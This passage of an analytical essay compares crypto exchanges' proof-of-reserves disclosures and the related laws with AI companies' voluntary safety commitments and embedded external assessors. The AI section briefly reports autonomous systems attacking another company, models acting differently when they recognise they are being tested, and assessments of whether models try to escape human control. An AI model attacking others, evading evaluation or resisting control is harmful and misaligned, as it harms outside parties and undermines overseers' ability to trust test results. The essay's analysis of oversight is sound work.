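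SAFU's rules require Binance to top up the fund if a fall in the price of bitcoin takes it below $800 million. As Chae noted, they set no deadline for topping it up after a security incident. Part of the fund also counts towards the capital that Binance must hold under its Abu Dhabi licence. Customers had their coins back by late November, but Binance had not replaced the money it keeps to cover thefts.

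### What steadied customers?

Estimates of how much customers withdrew after November 1 differ by a factor of more than two.

| Net outflow | Period | Whose figure | Share of $171 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.64 billion | Nov 1, 06:00 to 15:30 | Binance | 2.1% |
| $4.7 billion | From Nov 1, reported Nov 2 | Binance | 2.7% |
| $5.28 billion | 46 hours to Nov 3, 04:00 | Binance | 3.1% |
| Over $7 billion | From Nov 1, reported Nov 2 | Basis Desk | Over 4% |
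| $8.67 billion | Nov 1 and 2 | DefiLlama | 5.1% |

BNN Bloomberg's *Binance says customers pulled net US$4.7 billion after hack* (2026) gives the exchange's figure for net withdrawals. EconoTimes' *Binance Reports $5.28 Billion Net Outflow Over 46-Hour Window* (2026) reports withdrawals of $10.97 billion and deposits of $5.7 billion. Basis Desk's *Binance Outflows Top $7B as OKX Inflows Reach $445M* (2026) puts outflows above $7 billion. Thompson (2026), in *Binance Reports 2.1% Outflow as Estimates Point Much Higher*, says the numbers are hard to compare because the methods behind them weren't explained. Outside trackers can mistake an exchange's own transfers for withdrawals. Binance also has an interest in reporting a low figure.

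The outflow was modest by any of these counts. Claims Journal's *Binance Details $3.6 Billion in Net Outflows After Cyber Theft* (2026) called the first figure "a relatively soft blow". In December 2022, without any theft, customers had withdrawn roughly a tenth of Binance's reserves in three days. Four years of reserve reports may have made them calmer. But the two percentages are not strictly comparable, because many customers in 2026 wanted coins for which Binance had not yet reopened withdrawals.

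The timing suggests that the cryptographic proof did little to slow withdrawals. Net withdrawals averaged about $380 million an hour in the first nine and a half hours and about $45 million an hour over the next 36 and a half. Much of that slowdown had already happened by midday on November 2, when news of the $4.7 billion total came out, and that morning the press was still describing the proof as unfinished.

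The pledge and the snapshot's totals both appeared before withdrawals reopened, so there is no record of how customers would have behaved without them. The pledge probably mattered more, because a customer who believed Binance would cover the loss had little reason to rush to withdraw, and a ratio for ten coins couldn't reassure anyone about any others. The Straits Times' *Binance details US$3.6 billion in net outflows after cyber theft* (2026) reported that many experts praised the exchange's quick response and public updates.

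But FTX had shown that an exchange can make a pledge it cannot keep. Binance's pledge was believable because customers asked for almost $11 billion over those 46 hours and Binance paid them. As in December 2022, the payments alone were imperfect evidence, since Binance could have been paying the first customers with coins that belonged to those behind them in line. This time, the reserve figures made that less likely.

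### Rivals and regulators

No rush of promises like the one in November 2022 seems to have followed the Binance theft. Most of Binance's large competitors were already publishing monthly reports. The theft also gave customers reason to ask how well exchanges guarded their systems and how large a loss each could absorb, which reserve reports don't address. After FTX, customers had wanted to know whether exchanges had secretly spent their coins, a question that a reserve report partly answers.

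Some companies responded with precautions instead of disclosures. Aave, a blockchain-based lending service, paused some of its markets so that the attacker couldn't borrow against stolen coins.

There is also little sign that customers moved to exchanges with better reports. Basis Desk found that OKX gained the most, with net deposits of $445 million. Zhao estimated that only 6% to 10% of the money withdrawn from Binance went to rival exchanges. He is a large shareholder and not a neutral source, but the OKX figure is roughly in line with his estimate. Most of the rest presumably went to customers' own wallets, so those customers no longer depended on an exchange's reserves.

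Regulators were better placed than customers to learn what the proofs omitted. The financial regulator of Abu Dhabi's international financial centre oversees the company that holds SAFU and can ask how much capital remains, while customers had to rely on what Binance chose to publish. NewsBTC observed that neither a reserve proof nor reopened withdrawals can replace a full account of the breach, which Binance had promised to provide after finishing its investigation.

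The theft did perhaps revive interest in who was still publishing, since Alex Thorn pointed out Crypto.com's lapse a month later.

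## Have governments made reserve disclosure compulsory?

Governments have done more to compel reserve reports from stablecoin issuers than from exchanges. To protect exchanges' customers, lawmakers have mostly required exchanges to keep customers' coins separate from their own and to accept a regulator's supervision. As of early December 2026, no US federal law required an exchange to publish a proof of reserves.

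### Texas

The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 1666* took effect on September 1, 2023, less than ten months after FTX's bankruptcy. The House passed it 148 to 0 and the Senate 31 to 0. Exchanges that handled dollars and stablecoins for Texans already needed a money transmission licence. According to the Legislature's official analysis, the new law was meant to extend regulation to their holdings of other digital currencies.

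The law covers licensed exchanges that hold customers' coins and have either more than 500 customers in Texas or at least $10 million in customer funds. The Texas Blockchain Council's *Texas Takes Proof of Reserves Bull by the Horns* wrongly describes the two thresholds as if an exchange had to meet both. Banks are exempt.

An exchange has 90 days after its financial year ends to send the state's Department of Banking a statement of what it owes customers and evidence of the assets it holds for them. An independent accountant licensed in the United States must attest that the report is true and accurate. "Customer funds" include ordinary money, so the report covers the bank balances that most voluntary proofs leave out. It doesn't cover debts to lenders. The hypothetical exchange that was insolvent despite a 105% reserve ratio would have to reveal that $4 million of its customers' cash was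 missing, but not that it had borrowed 150 of its bitcoins.

The law's prohibitions probably matter more than the report. An exchange may not mix customers' funds with its own, use them to guarantee somebody else's trades, or hold them in a way that might leave a customer unable to withdraw everything. Where reporting is voluntary, an exchange that has lent out 600 of its customers' 1,000 bitcoins can truthfully report a reserve ratio of 40% and face only bad publicity, while in Texas the department could fine it or revoke its licence.

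Customers learn less than they would from a good voluntary proof. The law doesn't require anyone to publish the annual report, and the regulator's findings from examining an exchange are confidential. Exchanges must let customers see their own balances and what the exchange owes them at least every quarter. But the law doesn't require a Merkle tree or anything like it, so customers can't confirm that the total sent to the regulator includes their balances.

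An exchange can also replace most of the report with an audit under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which governs the accounts of American listed companies. Coinbase can presumably comply this way without producing a proof of reserves. The Texas law doesn't cover exchanges that do no business in the state, so it probably excludes the main platforms of Binance and Bybit.

### The PROOF Act

The PROOF Act (*Proving Reserves Of Others' Funds Act*, 2025) is the only American proposal that would write the industry's own method into federal law. The Office of Senator Thom Tillis (2023) presented the first version as a response to FTX's misuse of customers' money. Tillis, a Republican, and John Hickenlooper, a Democrat, reintroduced the bill in April 2025. PolicySoup's *S. 1405 (119th) Bill Overview* lists it as still in committee.

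Every exchange and custodian would need a monthly attestation from an independent auditing firm. The firm would verify cryptographic proof that the company controls its keys and that its reserves and liabilities are what it claims, "using a Merkle tree structure, a zero-knowledge proof, or another similar mechanism". The Treasury would publish each report. If no auditing firm accepted the job, the company could hire another disinterested third party, which might allow security firms such as Hacken to do it.

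The bill doesn't specify what counts as "reserves" or what ratio a company must reach. Its ban on mixing funds excludes assets in margin accounts, where customers borrow to trade, even though FTX lost its customers' money through borrowing by a favoured customer. Kraken's voluntary reports, by contrast, include margin accounts.

The attestation rules would also take effect only after the PCAOB and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants jointly approved a standard, drafted by a committee of the organizations that had submitted proposals. The bill gives them 18 months, but the deadline extends automatically by 180 days at a time until they agree. If they never agreed, the monthly reports would never become compulsory. That is a real possibility, because the PCAOB's staff warned investors against such reports in 2023.

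The cap on fines is also a flaw. An exchange that missed an attestation would owe an amount per customer or a share of the assets it manages, whichever is greater, with larger fines for repeated failures within 24 months. But the Treasury could not fine an exchange a total of more than $1 per customer or 0.1% of assets in a year, whichever is less. For an exchange with 50 million customers and $20 billion in assets, roughly the size of OKX in 2024, the cap would be $20 million a year.

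| Failure within 24 months | Rate | Fine | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 cents per customer or 0.025% of assets | $12.5 million | Yes |
| Second | 55 cents per customer or 0.055% of assets | $27.5 million | No |
| Third or later | 90 cents per customer or 0.09% of assets | $45 million | No |

Read literally, the bill forbids any fine above its limit instead of reducing the fine to that limit, so the exchange would pay $12.5 million for its first failure and nothing for its second. The sponsors surely didn't intend this, and an amendment could easily fix it. Even as drafted, the bill would make a first failure expensive and require the Treasury to publish the names of companies that had failed to comply in the previous two years. Crypto.com has faced neither consequence for its missing reports.

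The bill sets no separate penalty for a false attestation. An exchange that deceived its auditor might still face prosecution for fraud, as it already could under current law.

### The CLARITY Act

The Senate has spent far more time on the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act, a much broader bill that would divide oversight of crypto between the SEC and the CFTC. The Senate Banking Committee's *Section-by-Section Digital Asset Market Clarity Act* (2026) summarizes the text of July 22. Under that text, exchanges would have to register with the CFTC, meet financial-resource standards, segregate customers' funds and keep those funds with a qualified custodian under a regulator's supervision. They could trade against their own customers only in limited circumstances. The summary doesn't mention proofs of reserves.

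These rules would address FTX's conduct more directly than a reserve report. An exchange could not lend customers' coins to a sister company unless a separate custodian released them, though the protection would depend on how independent the custodian is. The bill would also treat the coins as customer property when an exchange goes into liquidation, a legal status that a reserve report cannot establish.

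On September 15, 2026, the Senate failed to advance the Clarity Act in a 49 to 50 vote, short of the 60 votes it needed, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026). Senator Cynthia Lummis later accused Democrats of rejecting protections for customers' funds. But EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026) notes that the vote was procedural and that senators never voted separately on the custody rules.

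The current text of the CLARITY Act lapses if the Senate doesn't act by January 3, 2027. Joseph Chalom, who runs the crypto company Sharplink, expects the bill to remain stalled until 2028 (EconoTimes, *Chalom Expects CLARITY Act to Remain Stalled Until 2028*, 2026). Even if Congress passed it in December, its provisions would take effect 360 days later at the earliest.

### Exchanges in Europe and Asia

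The European Union's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) has applied to exchanges since December 30, 2024. Member states could let existing firms operate without a new licence until July 1, 2026, at the latest. A firm that holds customers' coins must keep a register of what belongs to each customer and send each one a statement at least every three months. It may not use the coins for its own account, and its creditors have no claim on them if it fails. If the firm loses coins through its own fault, it owes the customer up to the coins' market value.

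The EU's MiCA regulation doesn't require exchanges to publish proofs of reserves. National regulators supervise the firms and can withdraw their licences or fine them. For a company that breaks the custody rules, the maximum fine must be at least €5 million or 5% of annual turnover. A European customer gets a legal claim and a statement from the company, but has no cryptographic way to check that the statement matches the coins the company holds.

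Japan tightened its rules after a large theft from the exchange Coincheck in 2018. From May 2020, its Payment Services Act required exchanges to put customers' money in trust and keep at least 95% of customers' coins offline. An exchange had to set aside an equal amount of its own coins to match any customer coins it kept in hot wallets, which are connected to the internet. An accountant had to check at least once a year that customers' assets were kept separate from the exchange's own, and the financial regulator could suspend an exchange or cancel its registration.

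FTX's collapse tested these rules, because the group owned a Japanese exchange. The regulator ordered FTX Japan to suspend business on November 10, 2022, and its customers began withdrawing their assets in February 2023. Customers of FTX.com waited until 2025 for their first payments from the bankruptcy. This is only one case, and FTX may have had less time to interfere with the Japanese business because it had bought it just months earlier. Still, the case is better evidence for compulsory segregation than any available for voluntary proofs, because no exchange with a sound, regular proof has yet failed, so there has been no chance to see whether its customers were safer.

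Hong Kong's securities regulator took a similar approach in its June 2023 guidelines for trading platforms. A platform had to hold clients' coins on trust through a wholly owned subsidiary, keep 98% of them offline, and not lend or pledge them. The ban on pledging addresses a gap in proof-of-reserves disclosures, because signatures and wallet lists cannot show whether coins have been pledged.

### Stablecoin issuers

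Congress has made something close to a proof of reserves compulsory for stablecoins. The *Guiding and Establishing National Innovation for U.S. Stablecoins Act* (2025), or GENIUS Act, became law on July 18, 2025. The act requires issuers to hold at least one dollar of permitted reserves for every dollar of stablecoins, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stablecoin Legislation* (2026).

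The GENIUS Act, codified at *12 U.S.C. · Chapter 56*, requires stablecoin issuers to publish a monthly report on how many coins are outstanding and the amount and make-up of the reserves behind them. The Center for Audit Quality's *Audit in Action What Does the GENIUS Act Require of Accountants* notes that people commonly call such a report a "proof of reserves". An accounting firm registered with the PCAOB must examine the report, and the issuer's chief executive and chief financial officer must certify it to a regulator. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to 10 years in prison, or 20 if the offence is wilful, the same penalties as for false certifications at listed companies.

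An issuer can't easily understate what it owes, because the coins in circulation are visible on the blockchain. The weak point is that the report describes a date known in advance, the end of the month, so a dishonest issuer could move money in beforehand, as Tether did for its 2017 check. But it would have to deceive accountants every month, and its executives would risk prison.

The duty was not yet in force in early December 2026. Regulators missed the act's one-year deadline for writing rules, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Races the Clock to Finish GENIUS Act Stablecoin Rules*. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had a rule by late October, and EconoTimes gives its effective date as January 18, 2027. Dechert's *GENIUS Act* describes the OCC's earlier proposal, which would also require issuers to disclose where they keep their reserves and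 how soon the reserves mature. The OCC would normally examine each issuer at least once a year.

Sullivan & Cromwell's *GENIUS Act Enacted* describes a version of the CLARITY Act that would have required issuers to maintain internal controls over their reserves and have an accounting firm test them annually. The Senate Banking Committee's July 2026 summary describes the bill's changes to the GENIUS Act only as technical and conforming corrections, so these requirements may have been dropped.

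MiCA's stablecoin rules took effect earlier, on June 30, 2024. Issuers of coins tied to a basket of currencies or to other assets must disclose their reserves monthly and have them independently audited every six months. Issuers of coins tied to one official currency, such as the euro or dollar, automatically need that audit only if regulators classify the coins as significant.

None of these stablecoin rules protects a customer against an exchange. If an exchange lends out its customers' USDC, the issuer's report will still correctly show a dollar of reserves for every coin.

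### Legal duties beside a voluntary report

The first row of the table describes a common kind of monthly report from a large exchange in 2026.

| | What counts as owed | Who checks | How often | Public? | If the report is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary exchange report | Customers' balances in selected coins | A security firm or the exchange itself | Monthly | Yes | Lost reputation, general fraud law |
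| Texas law | Everything owed to customers, including money | Independent accountant | Yearly | Not required | Penalties, loss of licence |
| PROOF Act (not law) | Liabilities that are the company's legal responsibility | Auditing firm or, failing that, another outsider | Monthly | Yes | No separate penalty |
| MiCA, exchanges | Each customer's coins and money | National regulator | Statement to customers every three months | No | Fines, loss of licence |
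| Japan, 2020 rules | Customers' coins and money | Accountant | At least yearly | Not required | Suspension, loss of registration |
| GENIUS Act, stablecoins | Coins in circulation | Registered accounting firm | Monthly, from 2027 | Yes | Prison for executives who knew |

Voluntary reports compare well on frequency and openness, but the laws have stronger rules on who does the checking and on penalties for lying. No law in force in the table gives customers a cryptographic way to confirm that an exchange has counted them, which is the main thing a Merkle proof adds.

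### Did voluntary proofs lead to the laws?

The PROOF Act is the clearest sign that voluntary disclosure prepared the way for compulsory rules. CryptoSlate's *Senators reintroduce legislation to tighten rules on crypto custody* describes the bill's monthly inspections as building on standards the industry already used informally, and senators could hardly have asked for Merkle trees if exchanges hadn't shown they were practical. Industry groups also backed the Texas law, according to the Texas Blockchain Council, which calls it a proof-of-reserves measure in its headline. But the PROOF Act has not left committee, and the Texas statute doesn't contain the words "proof of reserves" and reads more like an ordinary rule for brokers with an added requirement for an accountant's report.

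The GENIUS Act fits this explanation better. Circle was already publishing monthly reports with an accounting firm in 2022, so Congress was requiring something that at least one large issuer could already do. Circle's reporting was not purely voluntary, however. In June 2022, New York's financial regulator told the dollar stablecoin issuers it supervised that an accountant must check their reserves at least monthly. This was five months before FTX failed, and exchanges' proofs had little to do with that requirement.

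There is less evidence that the proofs delayed legislation. Nic Carter had hoped that regulators would go easier on exchanges that showed good faith, and four years later American exchanges still have no federal duty to prove their reserves. This could be because the strategy worked or because Congress simply failed to agree. Texas, however, legislated within months of the first rush of reports. CBS News attributes the CLARITY Act's defeat to opposition from Democrats and a few Republicans, and does not suggest that senators thought voluntary proofs had made the bill unnecessary.

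Proofs of reserves seem irrelevant to most of the rules on exchanges. The EU's MiCA and Japan's segregation rules could not have been responses to the exchanges' disclosure campaign, which began in November 2022. EU negotiators reached political agreement on MiCA that June, and Japan's rules were two years old by then. The CLARITY Act's drafters had nearly four years of reserve reports to draw on and still chose segregation and outside custodians. Lawmakers seem to have been trying to stop exchanges from using customers' coins, while the exchanges were trying to show that the coins were there on a given day.

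## What does the episode suggest about AI companies' commitments made after a shock?

AI companies have also made voluntary safety promises, some of them soon after something went wrong. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of those promises with exchanges' proofs of reserves, so the comparison is untested. The closest published comparisons are with bank supervision and the oversight of auditors. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, likening outside assessors working inside an AI company to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes a body like the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, to oversee the organizations that audit AI companies.

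### Questions to ask of a promise

In November 2022 the exchanges made similar-sounding promises, but some went on to publish reports for years while others published almost nothing. Five questions would have helped customers tell the promises apart. Outsiders can answer most of these questions from a commitment's published terms, before they know whether the company will keep it.

| Question | What happened at the exchanges |
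|---|---|
| Who sets the scope? | Binance chose to start with one coin, and Mazars performed only the steps it had agreed with Binance |
| Who can check? | Customers could look for their own balances, but they couldn't see an exchange's loans |
| Can the checker publish, and does the report survive a dispute? | Mazars's letter vanished from both companies' websites within days |
| Is there a deadline? | Most exchanges that promised a proof within a month soon produced one, while Binance set no date for its full audit and has not published it |
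| What follows a lapse? | Crypto.com has issued no platform-wide report since 2022 and still earns a top rating |

### Did a shock bring the assessors in?

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, each promised to let independent assessors work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI had already had an accident in which its autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made his promise after details of the attack had shaken the field.

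Altman's pledge of September 12 was also a response to Anthropic's, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Eight exchanges had followed Binance in a similar way. Governments were taking an interest too. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presents its own programme as fulfilling that accord.

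Outside testing is older than the attack. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of unreleased models since GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, lists 15 evaluation reports between that month and September 2026. It worked with the developer on 12 of them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside the companies might go rogue.

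The Hugging Face attack probably led OpenAI to promise deeper access sooner, but it didn't start the practice. Anthropic's reasons are less clear, since it pledged first and its systems had not caused the attack. Both companies had more experience with outside checks than most exchanges had in 2022, which should make their promises easier to keep.

### What the assessors can see

Anthropic was the first to act, announcing on October 15 that a METR team had begun working with employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members, who use Anthropic's equipment, offices and internal tools.

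Sixty-five days after Altman's pledge, on November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The table compares two of these pilots with METR's work at Anthropic. A dash means no fixed term is known.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
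|---|---|---|---|
| Length | – | Four months | Six weeks |
| Main task | Assess risks, including those from AI-accelerated research | Find out whether models try to escape human control | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Access | Like an employee's | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
| What the company can remove from a report | Non-public information | Confidential information | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |
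| What the assessor can still disclose | Whether the removals affected its findings | How the removals affect its conclusions | Whether the removals affected its conclusions, and which requests for access OpenAI refused |

OpenAI's pilots fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise".

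OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Exchanges made similar excuses for their first wallet lists, and several later published better disclosures. Mowshowitz sensibly welcomes the pilots while insisting that they don't meet the pledge.

OpenAI largely sets the scope. In September it had published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Assessors have some freedom within those limits. METR is to examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for good results, and can decide what to look for. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so it is closer to consulting than to a public check.

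Transluce can ask for more access as it goes. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI turned down. It would help if exchanges and their accountants copied this rule, because a reader of a reserve report usually can't tell which records the accountant never saw.

### Who pays the checker

METR doesn't accept payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. Transluce isn't taking money from OpenAI for its pilot either. By contrast, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly for its work, and that Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool. When it announced the arrangement, Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better but said that neither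 existed yet.

The exchanges had the same problem. Accenture probably depends far less on AI companies for its income than The Network Firm does on crypto companies, but it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with a company whose product it uses so widely.

Refusing payment doesn't make an assessor fully independent. Gyges points out that some METR staff have close friends at AI companies and that METR works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. An accountant with such ties might have to decline an audit. Gyges also objects to Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors, because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. That is a fair criticism, since a bank can't do the same to its supervisor. But Gyges concluded in September that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic, and findings METR has published since then make that conclusion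 look too strong.

### Publishing a disagreement

METR has reviewed what two of Anthropic's risk reports say about AI that automates AI research, and it has publicly disagreed with one of them. In May 2026, it published its review of the February report (METR, 2026). Anthropic planned to change the report, so METR also wrote an updated review, but it published both and recommended the original to readers. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR deeper access.

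On November 5, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) disagreed with part of the August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Mazars, by contrast, took down its Binance letter when the criticism started.

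The November review is good evidence that METR can publish unwelcome conclusions, but readers can't see much of the evidence behind them. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic has no veto over METR's reports. It can, however, remove non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold details that could speed up other AI developers. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

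Mazars gave its readers figures but no opinion, whereas METR gives an opinion without most of the figures. METR's readers have to trust its judgement, but they can at least see how much they are taking on trust. Few customers understood how much they were taking on trust with Mazars's letter.

OpenAI's publication terms have improved. When METR (2026) evaluated the model GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's post. Under the November terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information but can't object to a finding merely because it is unfavourable. An unfavourable finding from Apollo Research would be a harder test of these terms.

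Two restrictions could still hide a serious problem. Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research may disclose the refusal. Transluce can't publish any results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, and those may be its most capable ones. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's complete findings, but the public won't. Binance's snapshot after the 2026 theft had a similar gap, since it covered ten coins and left out the ones Binance had not yet replaced.

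OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is sensible for a security hole, because early publication would help attackers. It would defeat the purpose of checking an exchange's reserves, since an exchange short of coins could borrow some and then report that nothing was missing. A finding that a model deceived its users falls between these two cases. The company should have time to limit the harm, but the public should also learn that the company's own tests missed the deception.

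### Protecting children after a lawsuit

In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old boy who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his death. On September 2, OpenAI promised parental controls within a month, and released them on September 29. Character.AI, whose users chat with artificial characters, had faced lawsuits over harm to children since 2024. In October 2025 it said it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by November 25.

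The companies clearly made both promises in response to public harm. They named a specific change and a deadline only weeks away, and anyone with a test account could check whether the new settings existed.

It is much harder to check whether the settings protect children. OpenAI's parental controls worked only if a parent and child linked their accounts, so they did nothing for a teenager who secretly opened a second account. Character.AI had to identify which users were under 18, and only the company could see how often it got this wrong. Outsiders can see that a new setting exists but not whether it is enough, just as a wallet list showed an exchange's assets but not whether they covered what it owed customers.

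An assessor would need the companies' own data, such as the share of children they mistook for adults and how often their systems missed signs of distress. Brundage and colleagues list encouragement of self-harm among the risks AI auditors should examine. The pilots at OpenAI focus on whether the company can control its models, so they are unlikely to show how well it identifies children or detects distress.

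### The Seoul pledges

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments show what companies promise when no accident has just happened. Sixteen companies signed them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, explaining how it would measure severe risks from its models and at what point it would consider them intolerable.

At least half of the companies met the deadline. METR's list of published frameworks, dated February 8, 2025, includes those of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Several appeared just in time. Wildeford wrote from Paris, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, that Amazon, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI were all launching frameworks around the summit. A fixed date and an audience seem to have prompted AI companies to act, much as they had prompted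 exchanges, even without a panic.

The pledges do badly on the other questions. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, an April 2026 assessment of these and other voluntary promises by AI companies, rated such promises "failing" on four of six measures and "strained" on the other two. The companies decide what counts as a risk, judge whether they have met their own standards, and change those standards when they choose. The assessment found no accountability beyond the companies' own reports. That describes the pledges fairly, but some signatories have gone further, and METR had been publishing reviews of Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025.

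Companies have faced few consequences so far for changing their safety frameworks. Anthropic openly dropped a safety guarantee for new models, arguing that it made little sense to bind itself while competitors were racing ahead. Other changes may attract less attention, and *Silent Revision* (2026) aims to measure those that companies don't disclose.

Google pledged in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons, in response to employee protests against a military contract. It dropped the pledge in early 2025, citing competition and the state of the world. Wildeford observes that a company can abandon a voluntary commitment whenever it likes and may face no repercussions.

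Google's reactive pledge and Anthropic's earlier guarantee ended in much the same way, when competition made them hard to keep. A few cases can't settle the question, but whether a promise has a date and an outside checker may matter more than whether it follows a shock.

AI companies that abandon their commitments could eventually face more legal risk. Wildeford explains that judges deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do. If most AI developers let in outside assessors, a developer that stopped might find it harder to argue that it had taken reasonable care. This could give AI companies' promises legal weight that voluntary proofs of reserves don't seem to have acquired, though it would help only after someone had been harmed and sued.

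### Safety has no reserve ratio

The comparison with AI companies is weakest on measurement. A reserve ratio is simple arithmetic, and when Binance and its critics argued over which ratio was right, both sides used the same published totals.

No similar calculation shows how safe an AI model is. METR and Anthropic looked at much the same evidence and disagreed about whether a warning threshold had been crossed. METR notes that much of the evidence Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to combine it. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports wider doubts about the science of these evaluations. *Position* (2026) argues that tests of a model's behaviour can't verify the safety claims that governments now want.

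An AI model may also behave differently during a test. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) refers to its earlier work with OpenAI, which showed that models' awareness of being evaluated affects their behavior. An exchange has to borrow coins to make its reserves look better in a snapshot, but an honest AI company could publish misleadingly good results because its model had recognized the test. This is a strong argument for letting assessors see training records and internal use as well as the finished model.

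Cryptography can prove some narrow facts about AI systems. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) presents a system that lets an AI agent's developer prove to users that a particular safety filter ran before the agent responded. But the paper warns against advertising this as proof of safety, since the agent can still do harm even when the filter runs properly. In much the same way, an exchange can hold its customers' coins and still be insolvent.

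Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding from an AI audit may become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. They want findings to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. An exchange's snapshot of its reserves goes out of date just as fast, but the exchange can take another one the next month and compare the two directly. AI test results may be harder to compare over time, because a test designed for one model may be too easy for its successor.

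### People who can't withdraw

An exchange's customers bear most of the risk if it fails, and they can leave within minutes. People harmed by an AI system may not have that option. Hugging Face couldn't protect itself from OpenAI's systems by closing an account, and if somebody used an AI model to attack a hospital, the patients might never have heard of the company that made it.

This weakens the pressure to disclose. In the unravelling model used earlier for exchanges, a company publishes only if its score is above 2c/b, where c is the cost of a check and b is what the company gains when customers raise their estimate by one point. Suppose AI models had a safety score from 0 to 100, a check cost $1 million and each point was worth $100,000. The threshold would be

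2 × 1,000,000 / 100,000 = 20

and most companies would publish. If customers cared only a tenth as much because most of the danger fell on other people, each point would be worth $10,000. The threshold would rise to 200, and no company would publish.

The numbers are invented, and the contrast between exchanges and AI companies, though real, is smaller than it first appears. AI companies also have to convince governments, employees and large business customers. Exchange customers weren't especially vigilant, since Crypto.com remained among the largest exchanges without publishing new reports.

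AI accidents may also leave less opportunity to learn from them. After FTX collapsed, customers and lawmakers could see what had gone wrong and demand better evidence from other exchanges. Wildeford points out that the usual cycle of failure and reform assumes that people survive the failure and can make reforms. If companies strengthen their commitments only after each disaster, those commitments give little protection against an irreversible one.

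### Secrets worth keeping

Exchanges can protect legitimate secrets with zero-knowledge proofs, but AI companies have no equivalent for most of what assessors need to know. Anthropic argues that some safety information would help malicious people and that some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Both concerns are legitimate, but a reader can't tell from a gap in a report which one explains it. The phrase "could accelerate other AI developers" might describe a danger to the public, a loss of competitive advantage, or both.

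Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and sometimes to regulators, and a shorter version to the public. Transluce's arrangement with OpenAI partly follows this model. Brundage and colleagues also define four levels of assurance, the highest of which would let auditors rule out serious deception by the company. The best practice in January 2026 reached only the lowest level, and nobody could yet achieve the top two. Several of these researchers work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would benefit from more demand for audits, but they are critical of the assurance that existing assessments provide.

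### Why the reporting could last

A promise made in a panic, partly to imitate a rival, can become routine practice. Most of the exchanges that made the first promises, including OKX, were still publishing reserve reports in 2026, although the accountants had left and no law required exchanges to continue.

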